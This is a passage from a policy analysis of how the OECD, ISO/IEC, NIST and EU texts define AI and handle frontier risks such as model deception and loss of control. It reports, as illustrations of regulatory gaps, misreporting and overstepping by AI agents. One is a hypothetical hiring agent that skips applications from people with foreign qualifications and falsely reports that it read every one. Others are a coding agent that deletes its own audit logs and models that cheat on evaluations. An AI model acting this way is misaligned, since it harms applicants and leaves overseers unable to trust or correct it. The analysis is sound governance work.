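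Product law defines autonomy in its own way. The EU's new machinery rules call mobile machinery autonomous if it has a mode in which its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. *Autonomous systems*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out a flaw in this definition. If a safety function fails, the machine stops being autonomous, though it would be more natural to call it unsafe. A committee writing a standard for a self-driving tractor might have to deal with the meanings used by the OECD, ISO/IEC and the machinery rules in one document.

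#### How widely bodies adopted it

CEN approved ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard on 26 June 2023, less than five months before the OECD changed its definition. ISO/IEC's European edition (2023) has the same text. Standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt it by that December and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2022) lists identical versions in Japan, Australia, India and Brazil. In June 2025, FAME's *Artificial intelligence system (AI system)* (2025), part of a European taxonomy of automated driving, still presented the 2022 wording as the "current consensus". ETSI repeated that wording in its AI security standard six months later.

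A committee that disliked the definition could easily avoid it, although economists would expect lock-in when so many other documents depend on the text. For example, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management uses the AI Act's definition instead, even though CEN and CENELEC had adopted ISO/IEC 22989 themselves.

#### The two amendments

ISO and IEC are amending the standard, and their draft *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025) was open for voting and comment from 25 August to 17 November 2025. It adds 17 entries to the vocabulary, including "prompt", "token", "foundation model" and "large language model". It defines "transformer" twice, once by its use of self-attention and once by its encoder and decoder.

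The draft also adds a short passage on AI alignment, which it describes as ensuring that the use and outcomes of AI systems match human "values and expectations". It treats safety alignment as the part of this work that puts safeguards into a system and its use. The passage is at the end of the clause on societal impact, although the standard discusses controllability under trustworthiness. The passage covers how people use systems and what results, but doesn't mention objectives that a model might acquire in training. Still, the drafters were able to add alignment without first changing the standard's old definition of an AI system.

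They also left it unchanged afterwards. The draft goes through the standard in page order, and its first edit is on page 6, well after the definitions of "AI system" and "autonomy". DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, likewise describes only the addition of generative AI terms. The draft defines a generative AI system as a kind of AI system, so a chatbot has human-defined objectives by definition. This is rather awkward, because the OECD had used ChatGPT to show why an objective may be implicit.

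In June 2026 DIN still listed Amendment 1 as a draft, and ISO/IEC forecasts the amendment's European publication for 17 March 2027. The 2022 definitions therefore remain in force in late 2026. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment on 26 October 2025, while voting on the first was still open, and work on its European counterpart began that December, according to DIN. The public entries for Amendment 2 give no subject, so it may or may not revise the older definitions.

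DIN's project on Amendment 1 started in May 2024, nearly three years before the forecast date, while the OECD took just over three weeks from committee approval to adoption. Standards bodies are clearly slower, but slowness alone is not lock-in. There was a simpler reason to leave the phrase unchanged in Amendment 1, since its subject was generative AI.

### Whether the phrase excluded anything

The phrase "human-defined objectives" could exclude a dangerous system from a rule only if the rule applied solely to AI systems as the OECD defined them in 2019, and the system's objectives put it outside that definition. Such a system is hard to find, because the 2019 wording covered anything that *can* produce outputs for human-defined objectives. A model that deceives its testers also answers questions and writes code when people ask it to, so it meets the definition. ISO/IEC left out the word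 "can", which slightly strengthens the case for a narrower reading, but a terminology standard imposes no duties that a developer could escape.

The memorandum supports a more general reply, that a system's objectives, even implicit ones, always trace back to a person because someone always starts the development process. On this view, the old phrase "human-defined objectives" did not exclude any AI system.

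The reply works well for assigning responsibility. A company shouldn't escape liability because its model learned something unexpected, and the OECD's post says that responsibility for harm "ultimately rests with humans". But starting a process is different from defining its results. Suppose a developer trains a model to earn high ratings from users, and the model learns to flatter them. The developer chose the ratings but never defined flattery as an objective, and may not know that the model has learned it. Tracing the objective back to the developer doesn't help a tester find out what objective the model has now. The OECD would have had little reason to replace "human-defined" if the term had already covered such cases well.

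Actual rules are better evidence than either argument. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, took its definition of AI from the statute that contains the old phrase, but it still required developers of certain powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Its examples of dangerous abilities included evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The order therefore covered deception and loss of control under the 2019 definition, nine days before the OECD changed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 for policy reasons unrelated to its definition of AI.

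Later American texts rely mostly on separate definitions for these risks rather than on a general definition of AI. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by legislators in 2025 and published by the New York State Senate, covers catastrophic harm from a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention", among other conditions. The amended Act identifies a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill defines both a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior", the latter meaning that an AI system deceives its designers or operators.

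The EU AI Act has a similar structure. Its systemic-risk duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI *models*, which it defines separately from AI *systems*. If the final Act had kept the Commission's 2021 phrase in its definition of a system, the duties on the most capable models would probably have been much the same.

The phrase could matter more where the definition alone determines who has legal obligations. For example, the New York law on state agencies requires an inventory of the AI systems they use. An agency could in theory omit a chatbot on the ground that nobody had defined its objectives. That argument would be weak, since the agency presumably obtained the chatbot for some purpose, and no court or regulator appears to have accepted a similar one. On this evidence, the phrase permitted coverage of frontier risks, but there is no sign that it blocked or prompted such coverage.

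The 2019 definition's phrase "human-defined objectives" may still have affected how people look for risks. Someone who assumes that humans define all of a system's objectives will check for bad instructions and for good instructions badly carried out, and may not think to look for a goal that arose in training. That would be a real problem, but no known drafting record shows that it happened.

ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy seems more likely to cause trouble. Suppose a committee requires every "autonomous" AI system to have a working off-switch, and takes the meaning of "autonomous" from ISO/IEC 22989. The requirement would apply to almost nothing on the market, because suppliers and users keep some control or oversight over nearly every product. It would also exclude any system that already had a working off-switch, since a system that people can stop is not autonomous in this sense. If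 someone on the committee checked the definition, they could fix the problem by writing "automated" instead.

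## The OECD safety principle and the US risk management framework

In May 2024 the OECD revised its AI principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, to call for ways to override, repair or decommission a system that misbehaves. The 2019 version had no provision for stopping such a system. Before this revision, the US standards agency NIST had already published a risk management framework that drew on the OECD's work and included a similar provision. Comparing the two texts helps show whether standards writers had to wait for the principle to change.

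### How the OECD changed its safety principle

| Subject | Principle 1.4 in 2019 | Principle 1.4 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Systems function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" | The same, but covering security risks too |
| Systems that misbehave | No provision | Mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour" |
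| Information integrity | No provision | Mechanisms to strengthen it where technically feasible, while respecting freedom of expression |
| Traceability | AI actors keep track of datasets, processes and decisions | Moved to principle 1.5, on accountability |
| Risk management | AI actors manage risks at each phase of the life cycle | Moved to principle 1.5, with a longer list of risks |

The debate about frontier risks led the OECD to add the provision on misbehaving systems to the principle. In its five-year report on the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) proposed the provision in response to discussions about "humans losing control over AI systems", a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023.

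The principle does not mention loss of control. "Undesired behaviour" could cover both an agent that resists shutdown and a chatbot that insults customers. The principle also does not specify who should supply the mechanisms, whereas principle 1.5 assigns risk management to "AI actors". The OECD's summary of the revision describes systems that people can override "by human interaction", but those words are missing from the principle, so an automatic cut-out would probably satisfy it.

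The provision is less well suited to deception. Operators usually override a system because they have seen it do something wrong, and a deceptive model may do nothing visibly wrong. The provision also covers systems that "risk" undue harm, so a developer who suspected deception could rely on it, but it contains no recommendation to test for deception.

The OECD put its new wording on misuse in principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values. In 2019 that principle suggested "capacity for human determination" as a safeguard. It now refers to "human agency and oversight" and extends the safeguards to uses outside the intended purpose and to intentional or unintentional misuse. The 2024 report mentions cyberattacks and disinformation, and warns that people can repurpose adaptable systems for tasks their designers never planned. The new wording suits general-purpose models better than a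 rule based only on intended purpose, but it covers what people do with a system. If a coding agent deletes its own audit logs during an assigned job, its user is still using it as intended, so that case falls under principle 1.4, if any.

### Risk management moves to accountability

The OECD moved risk management to principle 1.5 because risk management applies to all the principles, not only to safety. The move makes sense, since the OECD had already asked developers to manage bias and privacy risks under a safety heading in the 2019 text.

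The move also changed which rules count as safety rules. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, match 74 kinds of regulatory requirement from around the world to the OECD principles. When they rematched the requirements to the revised principles, the share under accountability rose by 8 percentage points to 32%, while the share under robustness, security and safety fell by 7 points overall and by 19 in Canada. These shares shifted even though no country had changed its law. A crosswalk's estimate of how much attention a government pays to safety therefore depends on which version of the principles it uses.

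The list of risks also changed. In 2019 it consisted of privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The current list has harmful bias, human rights "including safety, security, and privacy", and labour and intellectual property rights. Safety, once a separate item, is now an example of a human right. Neither list includes deception by models or loss of control, although concern about loss of control had just led the OECD to rewrite principle 1.4.

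The sentence begins "Risks include", which leaves room for others, but the omission could still affect practice. A company that builds its risk register only from the named items will have an entry for copyright but none for a model that evades its operators.

*Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website about the revision, may explain why the OECD adopted a remedy for loss of control without naming the risk. According to the post, the principles address "tangible AI risks" such as privacy violations and weak cybersecurity, while the OECD deals with hypothetical scenarios through other work, including horizon scanning. But the post doesn't necessarily reflect the OECD's official views, and its explanation is hard to reconcile with the origin of the override provision.

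The governments may also have had other priorities. The OECD sent them a questionnaire in December 2023, and most of those who answered chose cybersecurity threats and disinformation from a prepared list as the main risks of advanced AI. Only seven of the 46 governments that had adopted the Recommendation answered that question. But one government said more work might be needed to assess how well the principles deal with risks from frontier systems, and called for additional assurance techniques and standards. Others complained more generally that the principles were hard to turn into practical measures.

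The next report on the Recommendation is due by May 2029. The OECD could act sooner, as it did with its definition of an AI system in 2023.

### What NIST took from the OECD

NIST's framework of January 2023 has four functions. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, *map* covers a system's context and risks, *measure* covers testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* covers responding to them. NIST divides the functions into 72 short outcomes, called subcategories.

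According to the OECD's 2024 report, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* builds on both the AI Principles and a scheme for classifying AI systems that the OECD published in 2022. The framework's credits show that NIST adapted the OECD's definition of an AI system, used its description of AI actors, and based a diagram of the AI life cycle on the 2022 scheme, with changes that give more prominence to testing. This material describes AI systems and the people who work on them, but NIST took its definition of "safe" from an ISO/IEC vocabulary, in which a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

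The OECD's principles most closely resemble the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the framework.

| NIST's characteristics | Closest OECD principle |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | 1.4, robustness, security and safety |
| Accountable and transparent | 1.5, accountability, and 1.3, transparency and explainability |
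| Explainable and interpretable | 1.3, transparency and explainability |
| Privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | 1.2, human rights and democratic values |

Only principle 1.1, on inclusive growth and sustainable development, has no obvious counterpart. But NIST could have reached this list without the OECD. In the law that ordered the framework, Congress had told NIST to define aspects of trustworthiness, including explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness and fairness. The members of Congress who wrote that list may have had the OECD's principles in mind, since they copied the OECD's definition of AI into the same law. If so, the OECD influenced NIST indirectly, through Congress.

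NIST also influenced the OECD. The 2024 report noted that NIST was using a simpler version of the AI life cycle than the one in the Recommendation, and the OECD then simplified its own. The report also cited NIST's framework as one reason to put privacy in the heading of principle 1.2. The OECD also changed "bias" to "harmful bias", the term NIST had used a year earlier, although the report doesn't credit NIST for the change.

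NIST clearly addressed stopping a system before the OECD did. Its section on safety recommends being able to shut down or modify systems that depart from their intended or expected functioning. A subcategory under *manage* calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" such systems, and for assigning people responsibility for doing so. NIST published this over 15 months before the OECD revised principle 1.4. The old wording therefore did not delay NIST, and it can hardly have prompted NIST's provision because it had no similar one.

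NIST also went further on severe risks. Its framework advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system if "catastrophic risks are present". It does not treat deception by models or loss of control as separate risks, but one of its subcategories tells organisations to consider how to track risks that nobody can yet measure well. A developer worried about deception could use that subcategory before a reliable test exists.

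### Extending the framework to frontier risks

NIST expected others to adapt its framework to particular technologies through documents called profiles. The first major profile for general-purpose AI came from outside government, when Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems and Foundation Models* in November 2023.

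The Berkeley profile keeps NIST's functions and subcategories and adds guidance for developers under them. For example, the Berkeley researchers use NIST's subcategory on the likelihood and magnitude of a system's impacts to ask whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Under a subcategory on risk tolerance, they recommend setting thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also tell developers to keep tracking important risks that they cannot yet measure, such as badly specified objectives. The researchers needed a great deal of new text but no new categories, which is good evidence that NIST's wording could cover frontier risks.

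NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024, as President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for. The profile kept the four functions but added a list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Some are close to the older characteristics, such as data privacy and harmful bias. Others needed new headings, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "confabulation", NIST's term for a model confidently stating falsehoods. A model that confabulates may simply be wrong, so this heading doesn't cover deception about the model's own actions or aims.

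In the draft it released for comment in April 2024, NIST listed misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" under the heading "human-AI configuration". NIST removed them from that heading in the final version, where it covers people who trust AI systems too much or too little, treat them as human or become emotionally attached to them. NIST did not explain the deletion, but it stated in the final profile that the document covers risks for which there was already empirical evidence and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

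The deletion is better evidence than most gaps in standards because it shows that the drafters had considered the risk and had a heading for it. No OECD definition or NIST category prevented them from keeping it. They seem to have decided that the evidence was too weak, or at least that they could not defend including the risk. The Berkeley researchers had started from the same framework eight months earlier and made the opposite decision, so the difference must come from who was writing and what evidence they required. Evidence of models deceiving people in tests has since grown, so NIST's choice looks more like a judgement based on the evidence at the time than a permanent exclusion.

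#### Misuse, agents and evaluation

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, drafted guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, for instance to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The guidance was a separate document with its own objectives, not another profile of the risk management framework. It covers only deliberate misuse by people, not models that escape control on their own. The institute could have covered both, since the executive order then in force included evasion of human control among the dangerous abilities of such models.

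The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on the security of AI agents. Much of the request concerned familiar attacks, such as hiding malicious instructions in a web page that an agent will read, but CAISI also asked about models that pursue misaligned objectives even when not under attack. The request therefore treats part of the loss-of-control problem as a security issue. Security work usually assumes an adversary, but an agent with access to a company's files can do similar damage whether an outsider hijacked it or it acquired a bad objective in training.

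CAISI's work on evaluation fits the existing framework more easily. In December 2025 it described models cheating on tests of AI agents, for example by looking up solutions to hacking challenges online. CAISI treated the cheating mainly as a problem for the validity of test results. An evaluator who follows CAISI's advice will check what a model did as well as its score, and may discover some deceptive behaviour. But these checks are not a test for deception, because a model can cheat openly.

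NIST is now revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It also asked CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. An administration can therefore remove established topics from a framework while adding work on some frontier risks. Neither instruction had anything to do with the OECD's wording. If the revised framework covers loss of control, the administration's priorities will be at least as likely a cause as the OECD principles.

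### The OECD's guidance for companies

In February 2026, the OECD released its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which helps companies apply both the AI principles and the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises. The OECD says the guidance is based on the work of an expert group of over 100 people from government, business, civil society and trade unions. The guidance had far more room for detail than a principle and came after the 2024 revision, so it was a good opportunity to describe frontier risks.

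The guidance follows the usual steps of due diligence, from setting policies to remedying harm. For each main step, the OECD includes a table of related provisions in other frameworks, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC standards and NIST's four functions. It warns that the tables don't show equivalence, because the frameworks differ in scope.

The OECD's guidance on applying its principles repeats some of NIST's sentences with small changes. One is the advice to have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST wrote this off-switch provision before the OECD had one, and NIST's version is more detailed.

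The OECD also left out part of another sentence it adapted from NIST. NIST gives three grounds for halting development and deployment: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. The OECD guidance omits the third. This matters for loss of control, because a model could pose a catastrophic risk well before any harm was imminent. The OECD has not publicly explained the change. It may have thought that imminent "adverse impacts", its general term for harm, covered the third ground adequately.

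The guidance does contain advice that only makes sense for advanced models:

- A developer that isn't confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one first.
- Developers should apply current alignment and safety techniques and secure their model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.
- They can release a system gradually and watch for evidence of risk.
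- If they suspend a harmful model, they should set a high bar for deploying it again.

The drafters took some of this advice from research on frontier safety. They cite a 2023 survey of expert opinion from the Centre for the Governance of AI for the advice on alignment. Their advice on suspension closely follows a 2023 paper on frontier AI from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which they cite for planning a response before deployment. They also warn that recovery may be impossible in extreme cases.

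Even so, the guidance does not name deception by models or loss of control in its steps for identifying and reducing risks. Its examples of high-risk AI come from the AI Act and the G7 code, and all of them are uses. They include uses that make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and uses in hiring, policing and border control. Loss of control is not something people use a model for, so a list organised by use will tend to miss it, for much the same reason that product safety law does.

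The OECD also chose not to compile a full list of risks. It calls this a "risk-agnostic approach", meant to keep the guidance "evergreen" as understanding of the risks develops. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), from Australia's national contact point for the OECD's business guidelines (AusNCP), describes the OECD's guidance as the most comprehensive available on AI risk management.

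Two groups that had contributed to the guidance were much less satisfied. The Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, supported the project from the start but concluded that it had failed to deliver. Its paper *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* argues that without concrete recommendations on specific risks, unions cannot easily identify where a company falls short of OECD standards. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, regrets in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the text does not identify AI's human and environmental risks, though it still finds the guidance useful.

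TUAC's argument also applies to frontier risks, although neither group was complaining about those. A general duty to identify risks will last longer than a list but will be harder to enforce, because a company can say that it looked and found nothing. The OECD could have kept the general duty and added an annex of known risks that it updated every year or two. The guidance's scenarios illustrate some harms to workers, such as an employer using AI surveillance to identify and dismiss union organisers, but none involves a model that deceives its developers.

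A developer could still fit frontier risks into the guidance's broader terms. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, such as an injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A model deceiving its testers about a dangerous ability could count as a hazard even if nobody had yet been harmed. Under the guidance, companies should also rank risks by likelihood and severity, and severity includes how reversible the damage is. Loss of control could therefore rank high even if it were unlikely, provided the company considered it.

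## The EU ethics guidelines of 2019 and the standards for high-risk AI

The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* are more directly linked to binding law than the OECD's principles are. The AI Act cites them, and European standards bodies are now writing technical standards for the Act's rules on high-risk AI. Members of the group that wrote the guidelines have said that it removed material before publication, including a section on long-term risks. If early wording can keep a frontier risk out of later standards, that effect should appear in the standards for high-risk AI.

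### What the expert group removed

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and gave it until the end of that year to write a first draft of the guidelines. The group published the draft on 18 December, received comments from over 500 people and organisations, and published the final version on 8 April 2019. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the drafting in detail. Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission, so the account is well informed but not neutral.

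The group had 52 members. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google and Airbus. Including lobby associations, industry held 26 seats, compared with four for ethics experts and ten for consumer and civil rights organisations. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told them that industry dominated the group.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, said the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated face recognition to identify people, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole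 document. Pachl attributed the deletion in particular to the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby association, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

The final guidelines still set some limits. Smuha quotes a passage under which nobody should develop or use an AI system "in that form" if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off. The group also kept several of Metzinger's topics, including covert AI and autonomous weapons, as examples of "critical concerns". But it removed the commitment to ban particular things, the part an outsider could most easily have held a company to.

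The section on long-term risks warned that AI systems might one day become independent of people, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this was very unlikely but should not be ignored. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. The scenarios remained only in a footnote, according to which some members saw them as possible long-term risks and many others considered them unrealistic.

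Klöver and Fanta do not quote Dignum or Floridi, so the opponents' reasons have to come from the footnote and from Smuha. Members widely accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether to include two hypothetical technologies among those risks. These were artificial general intelligence, a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can, and "artificial moral agents", which would make their own moral judgements and act on them. The members argued about both until the last hour of their last meeting, and the public comments were just as divided.

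The opponents had a reasonable case against some of this material, because the guidelines were meant to be practical and nobody in 2019 could have told a developer how to test for machine consciousness. But the section tied the possibility of losing control of AI to much more speculative ideas. An agent can evade its operator without being conscious, having moral views or matching humans at every task. A narrower paragraph on systems that resist correction might have had a better chance of being accepted, although no account of the meetings mentions such a proposal.

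Industry influence explains the loss of the red lines better than the loss of the long-term section. The two members who reportedly threatened to leave over long-term risks were academics, and Smuha writes that members' opinions on artificial general intelligence often did not follow the interests they represented. The group's procedure probably mattered too. It aimed for consensus and would vote only if consensus failed, so a threat to leave could influence the outcome. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but all of them signed, including Metzinger.

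### The charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger called the outcome "ethics washing", and accused politicians as well as companies of using ethical debate to delay legislation. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed. Haggstrom, who had helped Metzinger with text that the group did not use, quotes Metzinger's verdict that the guidelines' real substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

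There is some evidence that work on the ethics guidelines delayed work on policy. The expert group's second task was to recommend policies, including possible laws. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended this task in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. The suspension suited companies that wanted no new laws, whether or not they had sought it.

The delay was short, however. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that called on the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. It also asked for work on binding rules to deal with the "critical concerns". Any company that had hoped voluntary ethics would replace legislation was disappointed when the Commission proposed the AI Act less than two years later, in April 2021.

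The Commission also felt free to depart from the group's advice. In February 2020 it published a White Paper on AI without waiting for the group's final results. Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not even sent the group a copy. They welcomed the plan to assess some AI systems before sale, but thought the split between high-risk and low-risk sectors was too crude because successful applications tend to move from one sector to another. The Commission kept a high-risk category, but the Act defines it by particular uses and products instead of whole sectors.

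### From seven requirements to ten requested standards

The guidelines derive seven requirements from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Recital 27 of the AI Act repeats all seven and encourages standards bodies to take them into account. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. The duties for high-risk systems are in the Act's articles, and Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the systems themselves. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* lists the ten topics on which the Commission then requested standards.

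| Requirement in 2019 | Closest provisions of the AI Act | Topics in the Commission's request |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, human oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9, risk management; Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Risk management; accuracy; robustness; cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, data governance | Data governance and quality |
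| Transparency | Article 12, logs; Article 13, information for those who use the system | Traceability; transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, checks for bias in data | Data governance and quality |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None in Articles 9 to 15 | None |
| Accountability | Article 11, technical documentation; Article 17, quality management | Quality management; conformity assessment |

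The close match reflects some influence from the guidelines, since the Commission had used the seven requirements in its first plans for legislation. Gornet also finds that the expert group influenced the Act, but counts the GDPR and product safety law among the Act's other sources. The influence of the guidelines is hard to separate from that of these other sources. Human oversight, for example, comes first in the guidelines and has its own article in the Act, but the GDPR had already given people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

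The phrase "trustworthy AI" spread more widely than any of the requirements. Hennessy and Mügge trace it from the expert group to the OECD and ISO/IEC, and then to the "AI trustworthiness framework", a draft European standard that is relevant to nearly all of the requested standards. Gornet's warning about standards that repeat older texts also applies to this draft, which would then do little to help a provider trying to comply.

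### The standards and deadlines in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC created a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies and work in five groups. Since EU law changed in 2022, only the national bodies' representatives may decide on standards that the Commission has requested.

The Commission also follows the work more closely than usual. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it listed seven officials as observers in JTC 21. They explain the Act and comment on drafts but do not write or vote on them. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 gave the Commission provisional drafts of six standards in February 2025, and that about a dozen officials helped review them.

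The quality management standard, EN 18286, was still the only one of the main standards finished by autumn 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed 18 published JTC 21 documents in 2026 and 35 in development. But the published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which do little to help a provider show that a product meets Articles 9 to 15. The standards that would help most were still drafts:

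- prEN 18228, on risk management
- the prEN 18229 series, which forms the trustworthiness framework
- prEN 18282, on cybersecurity
- prEN 18283, on bias

Even a finished standard gives providers no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Parliament gives the late standards as one of the reasons. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control were due to start on the same day, but will now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices will start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

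Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that these changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mainly given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while Metzinger feared that Europe would regulate too little. Both could be right about different parts of the law, since a provider may face heavy paperwork on data quality but have no clear test for an agent's honesty.

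Some of the delay may come from the broad language that the standards inherited. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) found in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that standards writers were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions belonged in the democratic process. Whittlestone and colleagues expected vague principles to postpone this dispute. But the dispute concerns rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, so it would have delayed JTC 21 even if nobody had raised long-term risks.

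### How the high-risk rules define risk

Providers of high-risk AI have to assess risk in much the same way as makers of machinery or medical devices. In the usual method, as Pouget and Zuhdi describe it, the manufacturer lists the hazards of using or misusing the product and rates each one by severity and likelihood. It plots the ratings on a grid, often three by three or five by five, and a written policy determines which combinations it may accept. It must then reduce the other risks, first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards, and finally by warning users.

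Article 9 of the AI Act applies this approach to health, safety and fundamental rights, when the system is used as intended and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

Including fundamental rights is a large change for product safety law, which has mostly dealt with physical harm. Engineers can agree fairly easily that a death is worse than a bruise, but they have no comparable scale for privacy and discrimination, and the EU's Charter contains fifty rights. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could set thresholds for each use. For example, a consistent 20% gap between the scores of protected groups might trigger an investigation of a hiring system, while a system that controls access to medical care might need a lower threshold.

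The method also depends on knowing what the product is for, which is a problem with general-purpose models. Pouget and Zuhdi expect much of the work to fall to companies that build particular products on such models, even though those companies may know little about how the model was trained. If a model learned during training to conceal its mistakes, the company best placed to discover this might not be the one that must carry out the Article 9 assessment. The Act places separate duties on providers of the models themselves.

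#### An agent that hides its actions

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to shortlist job applicants. The agent falls behind and starts to reject applications without reading them, beginning with those that list foreign qualifications, because these qualifications take longer to check. It then records that it read every application in full. Nobody told it to do this, and the recruiter who oversees it sees a normal report.

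The Act classifies AI systems by what people use them for. It lists the selection of job applicants as a high-risk use, so the high-risk rules would apply to this agent. They would generally not apply to an agent that hid its mistakes while tidying up the code of a video game, even if it ran on the same model and concealed its work in the same way.

The recruiter is using the agent for its intended purpose, selecting applicants, but Article 9 still applies to the provider because it covers foreseeable risks in normal use as well as misuse. In 2019 a provider might have argued that nobody could foresee an agent falsifying its own records. That argument would be weak now, because researchers have since published many tests in which models misreported their work.

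The provider would still need to connect the concealment to a harm that the Act recognises, because deception counts in this assessment only as a possible cause of harm to people. If the agent rejected people with foreign qualifications without reading their applications, that could amount to discrimination, which is a fundamental rights matter. But if the agent skipped applications at random and the company merely missed out on some good employees, it would be harder to bring the case under Article 9, however thoroughly the agent had misled the recruiter.

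Article 14 offers a better way to deal with the agent. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system. The recruiter can stop the agent but has no reason to, because the agent's reports look normal. Although Article 14 does not mention deception, a regulator could reasonably conclude that nobody can effectively oversee an agent that falsifies its reports.

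The neighbouring articles have gaps. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically but does not expressly require records that the agent cannot alter. The cybersecurity rules in Article 15 deal with attempts by unauthorised third parties to interfere with a system, and the agent is not a third party. Article 15 also requires resilience to errors and faults, which might cover falsified records if a regulator treated the falsification as a malfunction.

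It would be harder to catch the agent before the company bought it. Providers must test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance, but there is no agreed measure of how often an agent conceals its actions. The Act also ties risk reduction to the "state of the art". According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the Commission takes this to mean established techniques and excludes experimental research that is not yet mature. Many tests for deception are still research methods, so a provider could argue that it had no duty to use them. The agent would then probably break the law without its provider knowing.

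A technical standard could close much of this gap with ordinary engineering. It could require the provider to store logs where the agent cannot change them, and to compare a sample of the agent's reports with those logs. Neither measure requires knowing why models deceive. The 2019 guidelines would have supported both, since they recommended traceability and auditability.

### Whether the deletions affected the law

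If the deletion of the red lines had constrained later lawmakers, the same topics should be missing from the AI Act. Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices, and it covers two of the four red lines that Metzinger described, at least in part:

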